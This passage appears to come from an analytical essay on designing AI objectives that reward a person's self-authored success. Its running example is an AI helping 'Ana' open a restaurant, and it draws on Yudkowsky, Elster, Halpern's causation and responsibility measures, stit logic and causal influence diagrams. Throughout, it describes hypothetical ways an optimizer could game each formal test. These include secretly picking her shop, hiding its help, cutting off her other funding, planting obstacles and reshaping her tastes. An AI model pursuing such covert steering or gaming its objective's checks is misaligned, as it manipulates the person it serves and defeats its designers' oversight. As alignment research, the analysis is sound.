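The condition has to mention the planner to exclude the forecast. Waller's test, applied as a strict ban, excludes so much that the AI's best policy is to do nothing. The test makes an exception for intentions that the person deliberately caused. If Ana had asked the AI to make her succeed, this exception would allow her coaching, but it would also allow the forecast.

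Garnett's test selects coaching only because of the table's assumptions about Ana. If she would be happy for an AI to pick her street in secret, the forecast policy scores 0.95 again, and it is hard to see who else should object. The AI would then have a reason to make her happy about it. Garnett anticipates this by requiring that her acceptance not result from subjection to a foreign will. The clause therefore has to cover the AI's influence on Ana's opinion of the AI. It leaves open whether an optimizer can pursue a success that its own planning might disqualify.

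## Can an optimizer aim at success that must not come from its aiming?

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, describes a version of Ana's problem that involves money. An ultrapowerful AI forecasts that a worker, left alone, will make $999,750. It wants the worker to have at least $1,000,000, so it hands over $250, and the worker then makes the forecast amount. How much of the million is the worker's own doing?

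### Two ways to count $250

Yudkowsky presents two opposing views of a case in which a worker ends up with $1,000,000. On one, the worker made 99.975% of the money and the AI contributed 0.025%. On the other, what matters is what would have happened if the worker had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen this and given them the whole million, so on this view the worker's attempt to steer their own future was an illusion.

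The two views hold different things fixed. Let e be what the worker earns by their own effort. If the gift is fixed at $250, the total is

T(e) = 250 + e

and every dollar earned is another dollar in the bank. A worker who stopped trying after the gift would have only $250. If the AI's policy is fixed instead, the gift changes with the forecast. A perfect forecaster gives 1,000,000 − e to anyone who would earn less than a million, and nothing to anyone else, so

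T(e) = max(1,000,000, e)

Below a million, effort makes no difference to the total. Working harder only shrinks the gift.

Yudkowsky connects the dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. Players who take just the closed box reason that the prediction would have matched whatever they decided. By the same reasoning, a worker who had decided to be idle would have received $1,000,000. Players who take both prizes would reply that the gift was already $250 when the worker decided. Designers don't need to solve the puzzle, because they are judging a whole policy and can work out what it would give a lazier worker.

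Now suppose the AI gives $1,000,000 whatever it forecasts, so the worker ends up with $1,999,750. This AI has given four thousand times as much, but on the second view it has interfered less, because T(e) = 1,000,000 + e whether the gift or the policy is fixed. Finally, suppose the AI gives the same $1,000,000 because it wants the worker to have exactly $1,999,750. The table assumes that this AI would adjust its gift to reach that total.

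| What the worker would earn | Top up to at least $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 | Bring the total to exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gift $1,000,000, total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000, total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,999,750, total $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | Gift $500,000, total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000, total $1,500,000 | Gift $1,499,750, total $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | Gift $250, total $1,000,000 | Gift $1,000,000, total $1,999,750 | Gift $1,000,000, total $1,999,750 |

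In the bottom row, which shows the real worker, the last two AIs write the same cheque and leave the same balance. They differ only in how they would have treated a worker who earned less.

"Illusion" is too strong a word for the top-up, though. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that a worker who pursues wealth is given a pittance and goes on to earn riches, while one who does nothing is given a fortune and stays idle. Effort doesn't change the total, but it determines how much of it the worker earned, from nothing up to 99.975%, and that matters a lot to someone who cares about authorship.

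Ana's case is harder because the AI contributes a choice of street and year, which nobody can subtract from her restaurant. But the same two calculations apply. Let k be the number of the hundred combinations in which her own decisions would keep a restaurant going. If nobody interferes, her chance of success is k/100. Under the forecast policy, it is about 0.95 whenever k is at least 1, and close to 0 when k is 0. If Ana had trained for two more years and raised k from 20 to 40, her chance without interference would have doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, but her chance under the forecast policy would have stayed at about 0.95. Once she has signed the lease, however, her effort matters as much as any owner's, because the restaurant closes if she stops cooking.

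### The same gift from a different algorithm

If the flat gift is acceptable but an identical gift from the AI with the exact target is not, then the value of the worker's success depends on how the AI reached its decision. Yudkowsky admits this. The dialogue's sceptic finds it "a bit scary" and wonders how anyone could build a helpful AI for people whose preferences depend on the exact algorithm it uses.

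Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care about more than the result. Someone trying to cure cancer needn't mind if the AI cures it instead, but someone who wants to make their own fortune does mind. If people don't want an outside agent to optimize them too hard, a friendly AI should respect that, even though the preference concerns the AI's own reasoning. Yudkowsky adds that an AI's algorithm affects its actions, since an AI that wasn't aiming for $1,000,000 probably wouldn't have handed over exactly $250. That is true of the $250, but a gift of a round million would look like ordinary generosity from either AI.

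Two commenters suggest a way to avoid looking inside the AI. The value could depend on what the AI would have done if the worker had worked harder or less hard, and on whether the results would have changed in proportion to the effort. In the notation used for Ana's objective, the score becomes U(h, π) instead of U(h), because it depends on the AI's policy π as well as the history h. This rule would reject the top-up and accept the flat gift.

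It wouldn't catch every planner. An AI that is certain of its forecast can hit an exact target without a policy that adjusts to the worker. It can compare flat gifts in advance, find that $1,000,000 would bring the total to $1,999,750, and commit to that gift however hard the worker tries. Its policy is then identical to the generous AI's in every row. The AI made its adjustment earlier, when it was comparing policies. If it had forecast earnings of $900,000, it would have committed to a flat $1,099,750. Diana plans the same way when she builds Ernie's zygote and then leaves him alone. To exclude this kind of planning, a condition has to cover the AI's reasons for choosing its policy.

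### Elster's by-products

Some goals fail because someone aims at them. The social theorist Jon Elster called these "states that are essentially by-products" in a 1981 article of that name, and developed the idea in a chapter with the same title in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. They are mental and social states, such as spontaneity, that come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce them prevents them. Elster also mocks the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor to charities.

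He describes two mistakes about such states. The moral fallacy is trying to bring one about. The intellectual fallacy is finding one and crediting it to somebody's efforts to produce it, when its presence is a sign that nobody tried. If self-authored success were a by-product in this sense, and Ana's restaurant really was her own success, that would be evidence that the AI had not been aiming for her to succeed on her own.

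But Elster mainly discusses people trying to produce the state in themselves, whereas the AI is trying to produce something in Ana's life. Elster thinks trying to produce such a state in someone else is self-defeating too, and discusses attempts by command and by behaviour designed to impress. An order to be spontaneous gives people something to obey, and a display meant to impress usually falls flat once people see its purpose. Both failures seem to depend on the other person noticing the attempt. Elster considers the objection that someone could get the effect by faking behaviour that isn't aimed at it, and tries to answer it rather than simply conceding that a good enough faker would succeed.

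Job guarantees may fail similarly. Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, considers the argument that the state should guarantee everyone a job because work supports self-esteem. Self-esteem depends partly on the esteem of others, who may think less of a job received as a "government handout". The guarantee could then weaken the link between work and self-esteem that justified it. Desmond calls this somewhat conjectural but cites studies suggesting that people sometimes presume the beneficiaries of preferential hiring are incompetent. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already replied that a guaranteed job is surely better for self-esteem than no job, and that colleagues probably care more about how someone does the job than how they got it. Ana's diners will similarly judge her mostly by her food.

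Desmond's worry depends on the guarantee being "highly visible". An optimizer aiming for Ana to have self-esteem would therefore keep its help secret. Yudkowsky considers the same trick. People may stop using their own strength if they expect reliable help, so an AI might pretend that it won't help. He rejects this because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

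Elster's examples fail for two different reasons. Trying to be spontaneous fails because the effort gets in the way, though a tactful host can avoid this by putting on music and leaving the guests alone. Tact can't help someone become a famous anonymous donor, because a donor everybody knows is by definition not anonymous. The AI's aiming makes Ana's restaurant more likely to stay open, so it doesn't get in the way as effort does with spontaneity. If it keeps her success from being her own, it does so by definition, as in the donor's case. Whether it does therefore depends on what the authorship condition requires.

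### What could "not because the optimizer steered it" mean?

The following analysis is original, not Elster's or Yudkowsky's. Suppose the designers require that Ana's restaurant succeed "and not because the optimizer steered it". That clause could be about the AI's reasons, Ana's chances, or the kinds of help the AI gives.

If the clause concerns the AI's reasons, a success counts only if the AI did not choose its policy for the sake of the score. But an optimizer always chooses its policy for that reason, so any policy it picks breaks the clause. Coaching Ana, hiring the actors and leaving her alone all score zero.

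A tie at zero doesn't solve the problem. If every policy scores the same, the AI has no reason to prefer coaching, so if it coaches Ana anyway, her success should count. But then coaching scores 0.45, which breaks the tie, and the AI is again choosing it for its score. Either comparing scores is enough to violate the clause, and every policy stays at zero, or the scores have no stable values.

The AI might try to get round the clause by delegating. It could build a second machine whose only objective is to teach well, because it forecasts that Ana will thrive as that machine's pupil. The clause would have to cover the choice of machine too. If the designers built the teaching machine themselves, her success really would be a by-product of its work. But they would have left her success out of the objective, and designing an AI with no incentive to influence her success is a different project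 from writing that success into its objective.

People can want this sort of success without contradiction. A father can hope that his daughter wins her race without any help from him, and then go and mow the lawn. His hope doesn't have to determine what he does, whereas an optimizer selects its actions according to its objective.

A clause about chances needs a baseline, usually a default policy: what the optimizer would have done if it were not trying to affect the result. Here the default is to leave Ana alone, which gives her a 0.20 chance of success. Suppose her success counts as unsteered only if the AI's policy leaves that chance unchanged. Every policy that meets the clause then scores 0.20. Coaching raises her chance to 0.45, which violates the clause, so the AI gains nothing by helping. It could teach her bookkeeping and then get her rent raised until her chance fell back to 0.20,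 and this would score as well as any other permitted policy.

Adding a margin doesn't fix the clause. If it allows any chance up to 0.45, coaching passes. But the AI could also follow the forecast policy with probability one third and leave Ana alone otherwise, which gives her

(1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.20) = 0.45

The coach and the part-time rigger have the same score, so a limit on her chance of success can't tell them apart.

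The clause could instead distinguish between kinds of help, permitting teaching but forbidding the AI to choose when Ana hears about vacant shops. Coaching then scores 0.45 and the forecast policy scores zero, as the designers wanted. But these scores depend only on the list of permitted kinds of help. If the designers deleted the words about steering, every policy would keep its score. And as with Arbital's list of permitted actions, the AI could still steer Ana through its choice of lessons. A general principle could replace the list, such as Garnett's test of whether Ana would reject the plan if she knew about it. The scores would then depend on that principle, and designers would have to check it just as carefully.

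### Better rules and no meddling

Yudkowsky's own proposal permits one kind of help, improving the general rules that everyone lives under. The idea comes from *stare decisis*, the principle that binds courts to follow earlier decisions. The usual justification is that people can plan and make contracts only if they can predict what courts will do. A powerful AI could likewise give people better rules, stable and simple enough to use for their own ends, and not meddle further. Yudkowsky observes that people pray to gods, but nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt itself to individuals. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined the AI fading into the background after setting up such rules, and vanishing once nobody needed it.

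He offers this as a minimum that any alternative should meet. It has clear attractions for Ana, because no one would pick her street, and if she trained for two more years, she would get the benefit.

As one commenter notes, the economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for predictable law. In a passage from *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that DBx (2024) reproduces in *quotation of the day 4617*, Hayek argues that people who obey general rules are not subject to another person's will, partly because the lawgiver does not know the particular cases the rules will apply to. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he similarly argues that the state should fix its rules independently of circumstances that nobody can foresee, which makes their effects on particular people unpredictable.

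An AI that can forecast Ana's decisions doesn't have that ignorance. Suppose a city's rulebook consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether cafés may put tables on the pavement and whether landlords must offer short leases. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rulebooks. If Ana would succeed under one in five of them, the AI has about 210,000 to choose from. It enacts one and never intervenes again. Every rule is general, permanent and easy to understand, but the AI has still arranged her success. The designers in the choice-engineering competition had the same kind of freedom under their fairness rule.

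Even so, general rules limit rigging when the AI has to arrange success for many people at once. If a second person would also succeed under one rulebook in five, independently of Ana, only about 42,000 rulebooks suit them both. Only two or three suit eight such people, and probably none suits nine. Real people's interests overlap, so one good rule can help thousands of restaurateurs, but that is ordinary good government. In a city of a million, an AI limited to twenty such choices could fit the rules to only a handful of people and would have to leave everyone else's success to chance. The limit does little to stop the AI from rigging Ana's success if it has been told to care only about her.

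The limit also depends on the rulebook being short. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposes that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute, that allows about seven million words, or a hundred thousand clauses of seventy words each. An AI could hide favours for a great many people in a law that long. Another commenter prefers an old custom, possibly Icelandic, of reciting all the laws aloud before each legislative session, which would leave much less room for hidden favours.

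According to a reply in the same thread, people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. That seems right for planning, but it isn't enough for authorship, because Ana could understand every rule in the city without learning that the AI chose them to suit her. Designers could try to restore the ignorance Hayek described by having the AI draft the rules from statistics about restaurants in general, with no information about her. This would make it harder to tailor the rules to her, though a very capable AI might infer a good deal about individuals from general data.

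Stable, clear rules don't guarantee that effort will count, either. The rule "Anyone who earns less than $1,000,000 will receive the difference" is short and general, and a government could keep it for ever, but nobody who earns less than a million can raise their total under it by working harder. One commenter suggests an unconditional income for all, which, like the flat gift, lets people keep what they earn on top of it. The designers would still have to decide how hard life under the rules should be. An optimizer that scored the number of self-authored successes would favour rules under which almost nobody could fail. Another commenter expects to lose all motivation to work in a world made easier than independent life.

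The proposal also rules out most coaching. The rules could entitle anyone to bookkeeping lessons on request, but a good teacher adapts to each pupil. Once the AI decides what to tell Ana about her lease, it is intervening in an individual life. If it keeps to general rules, she gets whatever the better rules add to her 0.20 and has to find out about the lease herself.

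## Can causation, skill or robustness tests detect rigged success?

Ana's designers could replace "through her own agency" with a formal definition. Logicians and computer scientists have defined terms like "cause", "responsible" and "sees to it" precisely enough to calculate with, so nobody would have to judge Ana's case by intuition. But an optimizer would treat the definition like any other clause in its objective and pick the policy most likely to satisfy it.

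### Was Ana's work a cause?

Under the but-for test that lawyers use, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ana's restaurant would have closed if she had not cooked, hired and set prices, so her work caused it to survive. When the AI runs the restaurant for her, the restaurant stays open whatever she does, so she fails the test.

The but-for test goes wrong when there is a backup. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw didn't break the bottle. The same problem arises if Ana's AI never touches her business but would have quietly taken over had she given up.

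Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with backups by holding some facts fixed. In the 2015 version, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if both happened and there is some set of other variables, W, such that changing X would have prevented φ while W kept its actual values w:

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

A further clause removes irrelevant details, such as Suzy sneezing as she threw. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Likewise, if we hold fixed the fact that the AI stayed out of the kitchen, the restaurant closes without Ana's work, so her work counts as a cause of its staying open. This seems right, for the same reason that an instructor's unused pole doesn't diminish the swimmer's achievement.

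The forecast policy passes both tests. The AI picks the street and year, Ana signs, and if she had then cooked badly, she would have had to close. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, so the more refined definition can't exclude a rigged success that passes the but-for test, including the one staged with paid actors.

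Both definitions are relative to a context, meaning everything the model takes as given. If the model takes the street and year as given, it doesn't represent the AI's choice of them. If designers add a variable for that choice, Ana's work is still a cause, but the AI's choice is usually one too, since she would have failed four times out of five if left alone. Designers could then require that the AI's actions not be a cause. But like Waller's test, this requirement would rule out coaching, since a bookkeeping lesson that saves the restaurant is also a cause of its survival.

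Engineers who train teams of machines, by contrast, sometimes want one machine to influence another. *CARGO* (2026) describes a way to train self-driving cars to cooperate, in which a car earns a reward when its action leads another car to do something that benefits the team. A measure like that would reward the AI both for coaching Ana and for steering her to the shop.

Better records of the AI's influence would not settle the matter. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on people working with AI, describes research that traces an AI's influence through a conversation. The findings suggest that the AI may do little to set the overall direction but shape many small decisions without users always recognizing it. The paper points out that such a trace can't determine whether the influence should reduce someone's professional credit. Even with a complete log of the AI's help,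 Ana's designers would still face that question.

Designers might instead appeal to what is normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that takes normality and typicality into account, because both affect what people call a cause. Designers could treat a shop an AI had picked as an abnormal circumstance and discount any success that depended on it. This works only while such help is rare, as with Greco's account of credit.

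### Making Ana pivotal

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility can come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person alone. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. Someone who is not a cause at all gets 0.

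Suppose Ana's restaurant will survive its third winter if any one of four things happens: her takings cover the costs, her sister lends her money, her landlord lets her fall behind on rent, or the town gives her a grant. If all four happen, the other three would have to change before the restaurant's survival depended on her takings, so her degree of responsibility is 1/4. The AI can raise that number without improving the restaurant. If it persuades her sister to invest elsewhere, the degree rises to 1/3. If it then finds the landlord a buyer who is strict about rent, the degree rises to 1/2, and if it also lets the grant deadline pass, the degree reaches 1, which means Ana is fully responsible.

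The objective rewards the AI for taking away Ana's other sources of money. Suppose the AI has already found her a shop where her takings have a 0.95 probability of covering the costs, and the three other sources are certain. With all four, the restaurant is sure to survive, but Ana's expected degree of responsibility is only 0.95 × 1/4, or about 0.24. Without the other three, the restaurant's chance of surviving drops to 0.95, and her expected degree of responsibility rises to 0.95.

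Chockler and Halpern note that engineers who want a fault-tolerant system instead need one in which no component has a high degree of responsibility. They also show that the score depends on the modeller's choices. Suzy's degree of responsibility for the bottle breaking is 1/2 in a simple model. In a more detailed model it is 1, unless the modeller rules out the case in which Billy throws accurately and somehow misses.

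They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the only voter in a 1–0 election and one of the hundred winners in a 100–99 election both get a 1. Halpern was already working on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. It averages what each participant adds on joining, across every order in which they could join.

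In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply this method to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and both brake. The first has an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance, and they avoid a crash if at least one stops, which happens 88% of the time. To calculate what each car adds, Mu and Najib assume that any car not yet counted does its worst, which here means not braking. The first car adds 80 percentage points if it is counted first and 48 if it is counted second, so its share of the credit for a safe crossing is the average, 64 points. The second car's share is 24 points, and the two shares add up to the full 88.

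The same calculation works for Ana and her AI. The AI could send her to a street where she would fail, and Ana could refuse to cook, so neither can guarantee any chance of success without the other. They therefore always split the credit evenly. Under the forecast policy, each gets half of 0.95, or 0.475. Under coaching, each gets 0.225. If the AI leaves her alone, each gets 0.10, and the AI's 0.10 is credit for not sabotaging her. An optimizer that maximized Ana's share would choose the forecast policy.

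### Intention, effort and difficulty

None of these measures accounts for what Ana was trying to do or how hard it was. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines praiseworthiness using both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with how much an act raises the probability of the outcome compared with some default, such as doing nothing. If Ana's default is not to open at all, opening in a random place raises her probability of success by 0.20, and opening in the shop the AI picked raises it by 0.95. She therefore gets more praise when the AI rigs her circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow these probabilities to come from the person's own beliefs or from the beliefs the person ought to have had. If the designers used Ana's own beliefs, the AI could raise her score by making her overconfident.

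People deserve praise for an outcome only if they intended it. Roughly, they intend an outcome if they wouldn't have done the act if it couldn't have affected that outcome. In one example, Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, because he would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't hurt her. Ana easily meets this test for intention, because she wouldn't get up at five to go to the market if doing so made no difference to the restaurant.

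Praise also increases with the burden of the act, which can include effort, danger and emotional upheaval. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that this could reward pointless toil, so they count only the burden of the least burdensome act that would have worked at least as well. Ana gets no extra praise for washing dishes by hand beside a working dishwasher. The AI can get around this by arranging for the dishwasher to break and the repairer to be fully booked. Washing by hand is then the least burdensome way to get clean plates, so Ana's extra effort counts.

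A fixed threshold for effort has the same weakness. Suppose a success counts only if Ana put in at least 9,000 hours, or 60 hours a week for 150 weeks, and the shop the AI plans for her would need only 50 hours a week. The AI can add the other 10 hours by finding her a fish supplier who delivers before dawn and a landlord who demands extra paperwork. Fatigue might lower her chance of success from 0.95 to 0.93, but that is still more than twice her chance with coaching. If the designers disqualify obstacles that the AI created, it can look for a street that already has them.

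Difficulty thresholds are harder to meet by brute force, but the AI can meet them by choosing obstacles that suit Ana. Suppose the objective requires that no more than one in five comparable cooks could have succeeded in her place. The AI finds a landlord who will deal with tenants only in Portuguese, which Ana grew up speaking. Most of the other cooks would never get the lease, but the requirement makes nothing harder for her. A threshold based on what is difficult for Ana herself would rule out this trick, but the AI could still pick difficulties because she would overcome them.

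### Seeing to it that the restaurant stays open

Philosophers have also built logics around the phrase "sees to it that". The version most relevant to Ana is the deliberative operator, which Horty and Belnap introduced in *The deliberative stit* (1995). ("Stit" stands for "sees to it that".) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains, the theory pictures time as a tree. At each moment the past is fixed and many futures branch off, and a person's choice rules out some of those branches without usually selecting just one. Ana deliberatively sees to it that X at a given moment if two conditions hold:

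1. X is true on every branch that her choice leaves open.
2. X is false on at least one branch that was open before she chose.

In symbols, the operator is [Ana]X ∧ ¬□X, where [Ana]X means that Ana's choice guarantees X, and □X means that X was already settled. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) builds on this idea to define obligations that a person is able to violate.

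The second condition seems to be what the designers want, because it excludes successes that would have happened whatever Ana chose. But the first is too strict. After she signs the lease, a recession or a kitchen fire could still close the restaurant, so signing doesn't guarantee that it will be open in three years. By this standard, hardly any restaurateur has ever seen to it that a restaurant survived.

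An AI could make the guarantee real. Before Ana sees the lease, it commits to covering any loss, replacing any cook who leaves and filling any empty table. Once she signs, the restaurant is open on every remaining branch. If she walks away, there is no restaurant, so the outcome wasn't settled in advance. Both conditions hold because the AI has removed every way to fail except declining the lease. Coaching her in bookkeeping scores zero because it can't rule out every failure, such as a fire.

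The AI could involve Ana even less by running the restaurant for three years and then, on the last evening, showing her two buttons marked "stay open" and "close". She presses the first. Her choice guarantees that the restaurant is open when the three years are up, and she could have pressed the other button, so she has seen to it that her restaurant survived. Requiring Ana to make every business decision would rule out the buttons, but not the AI's promise to cover her losses.

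### Success that doesn't depend on the details

A weaker condition would require Ana's actions to lead to success in most circumstances rather than all. People's judgments seem to follow a rule like this. In three experiments by Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), reported in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, people held an agent more responsible when the agent's action would produce its effect under more background circumstances. Two of the experiments controlled for how much the action raised the probability of the effect, so that increase alone doesn't explain the result.

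A panel of ordinary people applying the rule by instinct would probably favour Ana whatever the AI had done. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied chains of events in which a person and an AI together cause harm. Participants judged the AI to be more of a cause when the human set the goal and the AI chose the means, but consistently judged the human to be more of a cause when the roles were swapped, even if both performed the same action. People may assign credit differently from blame for harm, but the results suggest that they underrate the causal role of a planner that works through a human.

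Deery and Nahmias's test compares the planner with the person directly by identifying the factor that most dependably predicts an act. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, show that the test combines two kinds of dependability. A cause is reliable if many different changes to it would predictably change the result while the background stays the same. It is stable if it would still produce the result against many different backgrounds. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to poison an enemy. The assassin's decision is more reliable because the assassin can choose the method, day and hour, and each choice affects the murder. The boss's decision is more stable. The original test has no rule for choosing between reliability and stability.

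Reliability and stability can also favor different parties in Ana's case. Her decisions about food, staff and prices each affect how the restaurant does, which makes her the more reliable cause. But the AI is more stable, because it would have sent her to another street if rents had gone up on the first. Tierney and Glick report that Deery and Nahmias are prepared to call a person free and responsible if the planner can't ensure the result and so isn't its most dependable cause. On that account, the AI could make Ana the source of her own success by committing to a single shop with no fallback, at the loss of a little certainty.

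Rigging can also produce robustness, as it does in the shop opposite the hospital, where Ana would succeed with almost any menu. A robustness test therefore has the same weakness as Pritchard's safety requirement, which Temp's beliefs meet because of his hidden helper. The AI chose the circumstances around the actual restaurant, so any test that examines those circumstances shares this weakness.

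### A test fixed in advance

Designers could choose the circumstances themselves, before the AI does anything. Let D be a probability distribution over circumstances, fixed beforehand and outside the optimizer's influence. Ana's ability is then

A = Σ D(c) · P(X | Ana as she is now, in c, without help), summing over all circumstances c

Exam boards do something similar when they seal a paper before teaching begins. Because teachers can't choose the questions or find out what they are, they have to teach the subject.

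If D gives equal weight to the 100 combinations of street and year, and Ana's own decisions would keep a restaurant going in 20 of them, her ability is 0.20. The forecast policy leaves it at 0.20, because finding her one good shop doesn't improve how she would manage in the other combinations. If coaching teaches her enough to succeed in 45, her ability rises to 0.45. Real training therefore counts, though it hardly did under the forecast policy.

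The table compares three ways of using the test. It includes a policy in which the AI coaches Ana and then picks her shop. The figures are illustrative, and bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Policy | This restaurant is open after three years | Ana's ability across D | This restaurant is open, and her ability is at least 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ana alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Coach her | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.45 |
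| Forecast her decisions and pick the street and year | **0.95** | 0.20 | 0 |
| Coach her, then forecast and pick | **0.95** | **0.45** | **0.95** |

If the objective scores only Ana's ability, the AI neither gains nor loses by picking her shop, so even the smallest extra reward for an open restaurant would lead it to pick hers. Designers would want some such reward, because Ana asked for a restaurant, not just the ability to run one. The objective in the last column includes that reward, and the AI responds by coaching her past the threshold and then arranging her success as before.

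Ana is clearly better off than under the forecast policy alone, since she now has a trade she could practise elsewhere. But the test measures her ability, not whether she achieved this particular success herself. It can also reject a success that was entirely her own. If an untrained Ana finds one of the twenty good combinations by herself and works hard for three years, her ability may still be below 0.40, and her restaurant would then fail the test.

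### Who decides what Ana should be able to handle?

The designers must choose what goes into D, and their choice can determine whether Ana passes. Suppose 25 of the hundred combinations are in the market quarter, where most restaurants open, and ten of those 25 suit her. If D covers only the market quarter, her ability is 0.40 before she has had any lessons. If D covers the whole city, it is 0.20. Adding wars and famines would bring it close to zero. No choice is neutral, but a D based on where restaurateurs actually open would be easier to defend than most.

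If the designers define D as "the city's streets, whatever they are like at the time", the AI can raise Ana's score by changing the streets. A list dated before the AI starts work prevents that, but it goes out of date. After ten years, Ana's score would measure whether she could run a restaurant in the city as it was a decade earlier.

Ana's ability is also hard to measure, because she can't open a hundred restaurants or restart this one from the first day with the same customers. Software is easier to test repeatedly. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that investigates harm caused by groups of AI agents and grades each party's responsibility with Chockler and Halpern's formula. The system reports a grade only after rerunning events with the relevant messages changed. The reruns are exact because they use the same models, tools and random numbers each time.

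Ana could instead run short trials, such as a week's pop-up restaurant at each of several addresses chosen by lottery. If her chance of doing well in each is 0.20, she has about a 12% chance of doing well in at least four of ten trials, but only about a 1% chance of doing well in at least twelve of thirty. So a few dozen trials would expose someone whose one success depended on the right address, provided that the AI couldn't send vouchers to the neighbours that week. But doing well for a week doesn't show that she could do well for three years, and we could trust a three-year simulation of her only as much as we trust whoever built it.

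The AI might also train her too narrowly. If it knows the hundred combinations of street and year, it can have her memorize a menu and prices that would work for each. Her measured ability could approach 1 while she remained helpless on any other street. Designers can make this harder by drawing the circumstances from millions of possibilities and keeping the draw secret. Memorizing then becomes impractical, and the AI's best method is probably to teach her skills that work in places she has never seen.

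Keeping D secret does not protect Ana's character, because D fixes only her circumstances. The AI could reshape her tastes until she made every decision as it would. If those decisions would succeed in ninety of the hundred combinations, her ability would be 0.90, twice what coaching achieved. The test doesn't measure how she acquired that ability, so designers would have to add a historical clause like the ones compatibilists use for Sally, and decide which kinds of teaching it allows.

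Ana's ability can explain why this particular restaurant survived only if its street and year come from outside the AI's influence, as the circumstances in D do. A lottery could assign them, but Ana wants to choose her own street. She can do that only if the AI has no reason to influence which shops she hears about.

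## Can the incentive to steer be removed?

All of these tests evaluate a success that the AI has already done its best to produce. Designers could instead change the objective so that the AI gets no reward for steering Ana. The AI might still influence her, but it would never choose an action because of that influence.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with arrows that run from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories someone should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, and the person's fitness, which the program tries to maximize, is a utility node. The other variables, such as the person's activity level and the step count on their fitness tracker, are chance nodes. An arrow into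 the decision node marks information the program has when it makes the recommendation. Here it has the step count but not the activity level. A more recent paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), uses these diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

A simple diagram for Ana has two routes from the AI's action to her success:

AI's action → street → restaurant open

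AI's action → Ana's menu → restaurant open

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to its utility. To check, take the agent's best policy and suppose that X alone behaved as if the agent had made some other decision, d. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

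E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

They proved that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The street and the menu both lie on such paths, so Ana's AI may have an incentive to control either. Whether it does, and how strongly, depends on numbers that the diagram doesn't contain.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that picks posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for finding posts that suit those original preferences.

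### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this remedy into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs are an example, because it may be wrong for designers to rank them at all. Ana's wishes seem delicate too, because no designer could list the tastes she ought to have, and an AI that set out to change her tastes could do a lot of damage.

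Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

Their method scores an action as if the delicate state had followed a default action. Let a be the action the AI is considering, ā the default, and Z the delicate state. The score is

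U(a, Z_ā)

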